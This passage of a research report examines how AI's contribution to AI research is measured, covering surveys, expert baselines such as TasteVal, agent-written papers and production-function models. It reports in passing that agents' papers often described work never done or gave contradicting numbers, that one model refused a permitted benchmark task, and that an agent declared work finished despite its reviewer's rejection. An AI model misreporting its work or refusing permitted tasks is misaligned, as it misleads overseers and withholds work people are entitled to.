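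That would be a selection effect. Some of the laboratory researchers interviewed said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Someone who thought language models were a dead end would have had little reason to work there.

If selection explains the gap, future laboratory staff should already be more optimistic than their classmates when they apply, and the job should change their views little. Selection also continues after hiring, since people who lose faith in the company's plans may leave. The mixed views of the former laboratory researchers are consistent with this, but there were only four of them, and they may have left for other reasons.

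Hiring can change the average answer in a company's staff surveys even if nobody changes their mind. According to PyTorchKR, the junior share of new technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%. If senior and junior engineers expect different rates of AI progress, this change in hiring will shift the results of future surveys.

Money may also influence what people say. Nolan describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. Staff with shares, like founders, benefit if investors expect rapid progress. A professor whose expertise would lose value if AI could do research has a reason to doubt that it will. One laboratory researcher said that people in academia avoid talking about such scenarios for fear of losing funding.

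If incentives are the main cause of the gap, people should sound more optimistic in public than in private, and their views should change when they sell their shares. Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity, and those from the laboratories still mostly saw a clear path. Deliberate salesmanship is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap, though people can sincerely believe what benefits them financially. Commercial interests also don't always favour optimism. Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up in its research more modestly than the private version did.

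An Anthropic shareholder, commenting on the post *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic* on the discussion site LessWrong, admitted to being biased "in a ton of ways", including by a social circle, a stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know. The commenter said the value of the shares accounted for only a tiny fraction of the bias. People are poor judges of their own biases, so this is weak evidence that the shares don't matter. The comment is better evidence that social pressure matters, because the commenter had little to gain from admitting it.

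Local culture affects which views people can express without embarrassment. A laboratory researcher said the company's leaders raise worries about self-improving AI themselves and encourage staff to think about them. A PhD student said an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

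If culture is the main cause, people with similar tools and pay should still disagree when they work in different places, and someone who moves should gradually come to agree with their new colleagues. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. Staff at those companies also see AI improve first-hand and have money at stake, so experience and incentives would not easily explain their scepticism. But the professor's account is one person's impression from 2025. Local influence may also help explain the low gains reported by METR's staff, since their colleagues have good reason to distrust such estimates.

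Experience, selection and culture probably all contribute, but nobody has measured how much, and several of the observations fit more than one explanation. For example, participants often said that their colleagues shared their views, perhaps because colleagues persuade each other or because like-minded people choose the same employer.

### Following people who change jobs

To separate selection from the other three, researchers could ask a large group of PhD students the same questions every year, starting before any of them accept a job. In an invented example, the students estimate the chance that AI will run a whole research project without human help by 2030:

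| | Before the first job | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Students who stay in academia | 30% | 35% |
| Students who join a frontier laboratory | 55% | 70% |

The estimates of researchers who joined a laboratory and those who stayed were already 25 points apart before anyone moved. Over the next two years, estimates rose by 15 points among those who joined and 5 points among those who stayed, widening the gap to 35 points. Working at a laboratory therefore explains at most 10 points of the gap, which a survey taken only at the end could not have shown.

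The 10 points could still be too high, because someone who is already becoming more optimistic may apply to a laboratory for that reason. Asking researchers every year would show whether their estimates started to rise before they applied.

To separate the effect of experience from the effects of incentives and culture, researchers could study people who gain experience with the strongest models without joining a laboratory. A laboratory could offer its strongest models to 200 academics, choose 100 of them at random to start now, and ask everyone for forecasts six months later. The first 100 would gain experience but no shares or new colleagues. If their forecasts rose by about as much as those of new employees, experience would be the likely cause. The six METR staff who now have almost the same access as Anthropic's risk team offer a small test of this kind, though they were not chosen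 at random and spend time with Anthropic's employees.

People who leave a laboratory can also help show why its researchers are optimistic. If culture matters most, their views should drift towards those of their new colleagues. If money matters most, their views should change when they sell their shares, wherever they go next. If experience matters most, they should keep most of their optimism at first, although their knowledge will go out of date.

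### How the mix of respondents changes an average

Until someone runs such studies, a survey's headline figure will depend heavily on who answered it. Suppose academics give an average estimate of 30% for some event and laboratory staff give 70%. A sample that is 80% academic has an average of

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%.

One that is 40% academic has an average of

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54%.

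Each ten-point increase in the academic share lowers the average by four points. A newspaper that reported the first survey one year and the second the next could therefore wrongly conclude that researchers had become much more optimistic, when none of them had changed their mind.

Pollsters can correct for this by reweighting. If they want to describe a population that is 40% academic but their sample of 100 people is 80% academic, they count each academic as half a person and each laboratory employee as three. The average becomes 54%. The 20 laboratory employees now carry 60% of the weight, and an unusual answer from one of them moves the average six times as much as one from an academic, so the result is only about as precise as a random sample of 50.

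Reweighting also requires choosing which population the average should represent. Two sets of sector figures from the start of this report would give very different averages, and neither measures the number of researchers. In Stanford HAI's count of publications from 2024, academia has about 86% of the combined total for academia and industry, which would make the average in the example 36%. Its count of notable models from 2025 includes one from academia and 87 from industry, which would make the average almost 70%.

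Even if the shares are right, weighting the groups can't correct for who replied within each one. If optimistic academics are twice as likely as sceptical ones to answer an email about AI, giving every academic half the weight leaves the academic average just as distorted.

Reweighting also cannot show whose judgement is better, because the weights reflect each group's size, not its accuracy. Adding more academics makes the average less accurate if laboratory researchers are right because they have better evidence, but more accurate if they are wrong because optimists hire each other.

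To find out, someone has to compare forecasts with what happens. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Academics, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Sample that is 80% academic, 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
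| Sample that is 40% academic, 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Laboratory staff, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

A single event shows only which group was closer that time. Finding out which group forecasts better would take many questions on different subjects, with clear deadlines. One group might well be better at predicting test scores and the other at predicting whether a new method will work outside a laboratory.

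Few of the interview statements are precise enough to score, but one laboratory researcher came close. He assumed that the length of the software tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people, would keep doubling about every four months. AI would then reach 40-hour tasks after perhaps five more doublings, or 20 months, around spring 2027. METR also wants to survey the same workers again to compare their forecasts for March 2027 with what they report then. That would show which groups best predicted their own answers, though some of them may still be wrong about how much AI is helping.

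## Human experts as the comparison for AI systems

Evaluators can also measure AI's research ability more directly by giving people and AI systems the same work. They then judge the AI against the recruited people's performance, which is called the expert baseline. A claim that a model "beats human experts" therefore depends on who those experts were and how the evaluators treated them.

### How evaluators make an expert baseline

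Evaluators choose whom to invite, and those people decide whether the pay is worth their time. The evaluators may then screen applicants by their publications or a short test. Strict screening raises the human baseline and makes the AI look worse. Excluding failed attempts has the same effect. Suppose ten people try a task, three fail and score 0, and the other seven average 0.8. The mean is 0.56 with the failures and 0.8 without them, so an AI system that scores 0.7 beats the first baseline but not the second.

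Preparation matters too, because a model has already been trained on much of the research literature, while an expert may need a day to catch up on a neighbouring subject. The evaluator's choice of time limit can also determine which side does better. In RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research-engineering problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that AI agents of that period did better than experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones.

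The last choice is how to combine the experts' attempts into one baseline. If three experts reach a target score after 10, 20 and 40 hours of chip time, a model that reaches it after 10 has matched the best expert and used half the chip time of the middle one. The middle expert is the better comparison for an employer who wants to know whether AI can do a typical researcher's job, while the best expert is more useful for judging whether AI has passed human ability. However, the best expert's result depends on how many people were tested, since the best of thirty will usually be better than the best of three.

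Readers need to know who the human participants were and what conditions they worked under. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state at least how much time and which resources the participants had. It warns that poor conditions can artificially lower the human baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers in which people judged long computer-written texts and found that the papers often omitted important facts, including who the judges were.

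### TasteVal

In the most detailed recent comparison, *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts and tested 20 models. They aimed to measure the experimental part of research taste, which is how well a researcher designs experiments and interprets the results once someone else has chosen the problem.

They keep the eight tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but published one task they had decided not to use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error on clean text across the nine languages.

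The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same for every participant, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, so an expert who programs slowly is at little disadvantage. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time. Time spent thinking does not count towards the 40-hour limit.

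The experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject and writing a short literature review before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

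Jaffe and Sherburn express the results as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the experts needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score.

An expert and a model rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of their final scores. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach that score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. A model's overall multiplier is a geometric mean, taken first over its six attempts at each task and then over the tasks.

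Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mostly because multipliers vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing every model on the other seven lowers its multiplier only to 2.25.

When both sides had used their full budgets, Opus 5.5's improvement over a naive solution was only 14% larger than the experts', so its solutions were not 2.3 times as good. Its main advantage was speed. It also cost much less, averaging $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

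The baseline is demanding in that it compares a model's average attempt with the best human attempt, but it may be too easy in other respects. A monitoring program rejected 5.6 proposed experiments per attempt in the best human attempts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Most rejections of human proposals were for leaving out information the coding agent needed. Across all the experts, the share of proposals rejected was 69% lower in the last ten chip-hours than in the first ten, so the experts were apparently still learning how to give instructions when the test began. The rejected proposals used no chip time, but a practice task beforehand would have saved the experts some of their own time.

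The strongest experts were better than models at telling a real improvement from luck. In their first experiment, they measured how much results varied by chance, and they later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Every task also provided a quick and reliable score, which researchers at a laboratory often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this harder version. Their results might have fallen just as much, in which case the model would have kept its lead.

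### What if other experts had taken part?

Jaffe and Sherburn do not break down the results by employer, so readers cannot tell whether the experts from OpenAI did better than those from Oxford. They value the experts' time at $119 an hour, or roughly $240,000 for a full year. That is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spends on its average employee, so the people whom the large laboratories value most may well have chosen not to take part.

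Imagine that a group who did not take part would need only half as much compute as this baseline to reach any given score. Opus 5.5's multiplier would then be 2.3 ÷ 2 = 1.15. On TasteVal, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, so AI would need about three months to make up the difference. For a group k times as efficient as the baseline, the multiplier is 2.3 ÷ k and the delay is 3.0 × log₂ k months:

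| Efficiency of the new group, relative to the baseline | Multiplier for Opus 5.5 | 95% interval | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | none |
| 1.5 times | 1.53 | 0.77–2.91 | 1.8 months |
| 2 times | 1.15 | 0.58–2.19 | 3.0 months |
| 4 times | 0.58 | 0.29–1.09 | 6.0 months |

If the experts were twice as efficient, the interval would include 1, and the data could no longer show that Opus 5.5 was ahead. Recruitment could therefore determine whether a headline reports that AI has overtaken human experts. It has much less effect on the date when AI does so, provided the trend continues. Experts twice as efficient would delay that date by one doubling time, which has an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

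These sums are approximate because they assume that the new experts would be better by the same factor on every task and at every score. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared Opus 5.5 with the experts only indirectly, by comparing it with Opus 5.0 and converting the result into human units with ratios that vary up to ninefold between tasks. Actually using different experts would require recalculating everything.

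Recruiting more experts of the same kind would also raise the standard. TasteVal had an average of three experts per task. The best of three people is typically 0.85 standard deviations above average, and the best of ten is typically 1.54 above. If one standard deviation is a factor of two in efficiency, the best of ten experts would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the best of three, and the multiplier of 2.3 would fall to about 1.4.

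Hiring veterans of the largest training runs might not change the result much. Every TasteVal task fits on one chip, so their knowledge of what goes wrong at full scale would seldom help. For the same reason, a model that beat them on TasteVal would not have shown that it could lead a main training run.

### Comparing people and agents by cost

An employer may care more about total cost than about chip time. METR (2026) proposes a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

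METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contestants instead of recruiting people to compete. They estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours in total and improved the speed by 9.8%. Using these interviews and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

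METR then gave agents up to $10,000 each for chips and model use. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for two older models. For Opus 4.8, that is equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.3%. These figures change a lot if the estimate of human cost is wrong:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
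| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The ranking of the two models even reverses at the lowest cost. The human cost is hard to estimate because people spend so much time on ideas that don't work. One contestant, who had set 18 records, estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about the contest. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 that METR got from the interviews. Counting this time would raise the human cost and make the agents look better by comparison. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest.

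Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 have since done better than Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 18 models on a related contest. The measure stops working once an agent gets better results than experts at every budget, and this may already be happening on some problems. On four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted costs, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, so it had no expenditure horizon there.

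### When the experts are the judges

Speedruns and TasteVal tasks have a numerical score to improve, but when research has no such score, experts have to judge the finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

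The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on the questions. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

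People who have spent months on a question can spot a weak answer far better than an ordinary reviewer. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the experts in this study knew that an AI had written the papers they judged, and they may have preferred their own approach. Reviewers of both papers also helped write the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews. They also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

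A fairer test would give human researchers the same six days. The original authors had months and used far more chip time, and a good PhD student might also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in a week. But lack of time doesn't seem to be the only reason the agents failed. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, after its own reviewing program had again recommended rejection.

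On TasteVal, the same model, Opus 4.8, had a compute multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly level with the best experts when it had a clear score to improve. Yet experts firmly rejected two papers it wrote. Both results would make sense if the model lacked judgement about which evidence would settle a question. They may be less informative about newer models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test on more papers.

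*Into the Unknown* (2026), a larger study from October, also found that agents' papers fell short. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied directions for follow-up research from their own unpublished work and listed the conditions that a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting in their two final papers, where the main agent had instructions to check its helpers' results.

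Experts' opinions of an idea can change once they see it carried out. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes earlier work in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, reviewers preferred the finished projects based on human ideas.

### When experts disagree

A model can't match expert judgement if the experts don't agree on what good judgement is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers came from the training programme MATS and the research centre Constellation, and had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

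Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. After discussion, agreement across all levels of confidence was 49%. Among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, but the 68% figure rests on only 65 comparisons, so chance could explain much of the rise.

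For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the original researcher's ranking of these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

The 77% human figure therefore applies to cases chosen because one expert saw a clear difference. On a random pair of proposals, a second researcher might do no better than Fable 5. The models also had no one to discuss the proposals with. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

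Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which discussion can easily fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Employers probably influence both the expectations and the weights. If engineers from a large laboratory had supplied the preferences, the same model might have received quite a different score.

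### Programmers who won't work without AI

Measuring what AI adds to people's work requires a comparison group that works without it, and such groups are becoming hard to find. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Trials like this are more reliable than self-reported speed-ups, but only if participants are willing to work either with or without AI.

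Many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI by the time of METR's follow-up study, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

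For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven take 9 hours and three take 2, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If she leaves the three tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

In the follow-up, ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and 47 new programmers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of their size.

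The same difficulty affects comparisons between experts and models. TasteVal's experts had an AI agent to write their code, but they could not ask a model which experiment to try next, which many researchers would now do at work. A laboratory staffing a project needs to know how an expert with a model compares with the model alone. METR thinks an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organise.

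## Researcher numbers in models of AI progress

Comparing how well people and agents do a research task doesn't show how much sooner the next model would arrive if a laboratory had twice as many researchers, because the extra researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Economists study this effect with a production function, a formula that gives the output of a process from the amounts of its inputs. For AI research, the two main inputs are research labour, L, and experimental compute, K.

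### People, chips and research effort

A common choice is the constant-elasticity form:

F = [a L^r + (1 − a) K^r]^(1/r)

F is total research effort, a is the weight on labour, and r sets how easily people and chips can replace each other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use 2% more compute per researcher. Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

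Suppose a is 0.5 and a laboratory starts with L = K = 1, so F is also 1. With an elasticity of 1, r is 0 and the formula becomes L^0.5 × K^0.5. Doubling labour then raises F by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

F = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/K).

Doubling labour now gives 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) = 1.33, a rise of 33%. Adding more labour shrinks the first term towards zero, so without more compute F cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

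| Elasticity | F with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10.0 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.61 | 35.4 |

The value of the elasticity makes a very large difference to a laboratory that could run a hundred AI researchers for every human, but little difference to one that plans to double its staff, unless the elasticity is close to zero.

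Progress also depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the equation

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can reach the same capability with half the training compute, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls stepping on toes. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling both people and chips would raise the rate by only 62%.

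### Whom to count

In practice, economists often use whatever figure for L they can get. Business databases tend to count everyone at a company, including lawyers and salespeople. A count of technical staff excludes those people but still combines engineers who keep a chatbot running with those who train its successor. Author lists come closer to counting researchers, but only 30 of Olmo 3's 67 authors are core contributors, and the GPT-4.5 system card names nobody.

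Managers are hard to count because the formula weights all labour equally. A head of research who moves 4,000 chips to a better project may contribute more to progress than 50 engineers, but adds only 1 to L. L usually excludes outsiders, even when a laboratory relies on their work. OpenAI built GPT on Google's transformer, and Thinking Machines Lab built its pretraining library from public code. Counting only a laboratory's own staff therefore credits them with progress that came partly from rivals, universities and open-source developers.

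AI agents are now the hardest case for measuring L. In August 2026, agents in Anthropic's research organisation worked 19 hours for every hour worked by an employee. Counting an agent's hour as equal to an employee's would multiply L by 20, which is surely too much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the compute that runs the agents by an adjustment for their capability, but the right adjustment is very uncertain.

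The choice can change what a model implies about research. Imagine a laboratory whose experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow ninefold in two years. With a = 0.5 and an elasticity of 1:

| Who counts as labour | At the start | Two years later | Growth in F | Efficiency gain per 1% of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6.7 times | 1.15% |
| Technical staff | 500 | 2,000 | 6.0 times | 1.23% |
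| People who design experiments | 200 | 400 | 4.2 times | 1.52% |
| Those people, plus agents worth 3,600 more | 200 | 4,000 | 13.4 times | 0.85% |

An economist who used the narrowest count would conclude that research pays off very well, while one who included the agents would conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. If the company's total staff had always been five times its number of experiment designers, the counts of people would all have grown at the same rate and led to the same conclusion. They grow at different rates when the mix of staff changes, as it probably does when a laboratory begins selling a popular product.

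### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so if chips can easily replace people, laboratories should have used far more compute per employee.

The first version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution between people and compute of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes. A laboratory short of chips could compensate by thinking harder to choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

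The second version accounts for the growth of AI models. If a laboratory has ten times as much research compute but its largest model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more experiments near full size than before. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

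The two versions have opposite implications for a software-only intelligence explosion, one with a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion could happen if φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier researchers considered possible. With an elasticity below 1, φ alone would have to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

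The data are too weak to distinguish between the versions. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts include all staff, and the economists had to estimate wages for many of the years from sources such as job advertisements. If the share of non-researchers grew, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show, and the true elasticity in the first version would be higher than 2.58.

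Research compute is the roughest figure. Based on a press report of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute at every laboratory. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its R&D compute that year. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor everywhere would not affect the elasticity. But a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

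The first version probably describes research whose results carry over from small models to large ones, such as tuning a data mix. The second seems more accurate for work on faults and gains that appear only at full size. If so, the elasticity depends on the kind of research a laboratory does.

### When progress would speed itself up

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

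On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so keeping up the pace through another tripling takes three times the effort. If the better models can supply all that extra effort, the pace no longer depends on hiring people or buying chips. If they supply more, progress accelerates. The threshold for sustaining the pace this way is about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

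Their estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when evidence that AI helped engineers was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff have since reported producing four times as much with AI, and a fourfold increase over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, so progress would not yet sustain itself.

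This calculation is very rough. The fourfold figure is a self-report, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also refers to Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. However, the recent gain could be higher than the average. If AI had doubled output over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is increasing and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

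Headcounts also affect the threshold, but modestly. If total staff tripled each year while the number of researchers only doubled, and labour made up a third of research spending, counting only researchers instead of all staff would lower the threshold from 15.4% to 13.5%. The difference shrinks as compute takes up more of the budget.

AI could also speed up one part of research and then stall. In a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. But if a job has two 50-hour steps and AI makes one of them 52 times as fast, the total only falls from 100 hours to about 51. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.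 It would last longer if AI then began to speed up the other step.

### Code, researchers and overall progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

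Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise means for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, AI helps with nothing else, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This result hardly changes with the elasticity. Output rises by 2.75 times if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 2.91 times if it is 2. At 0.5, researchers with plenty of code spend more time on other things, so they must write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. At 2, they spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of 4.8 times is enough.

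The quality of the code matters more. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty is large. Adjusting for the same wordiness at Anthropic, and for AI helping more with unimportant code, lowers the estimated increase in output to about 2 times. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a program that diagrams a project's tasks. Kwa's central guess is 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

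Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. If 100 engineers each merge eight times as much code as before, and 50 salespeople start writing small scripts and each merge a twentieth as much as an engineer now does, the average per contributor rises only 5.5 times. The more salespeople are counted as contributors, the lower the average, even though the engineers' productivity is the same.

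The company's overall pace rises less than its researchers' output, because they still wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested:

pace of R&D = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If effective labour rises 2.8 times and compute stays the same, the pace rises only 1.8 times. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour. Headlines about an eightfold, a threefold and a less than twofold gain can therefore describe the same research effort without contradicting each other. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) also reported a smaller gain in value than in speed.

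In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows that OpenAI considered these models worth a lot of compute, but it is little evidence of how much they accomplished.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Chief executives also began to treat the acceleration as a reason for caution. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in an essay on 12 September, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR staff were already at Anthropic measuring that pace.

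Bot Mutiny mainly uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was therefore making about two years' worth of progress per year, measured by its earlier pace.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Adding models from other laboratories lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so a twofold gain on the index does not necessarily mean a twofold gain in designing research.

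METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

But R&D compute also includes experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that these account for much of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has good reason to buy more chips to test their extra ideas. Suppose effective labour doubles and R&D compute also doubles beyond its usual growth. By Greenblatt's formula, the pace of progress would double, but AI assistance alone would have raised it by only 46%. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

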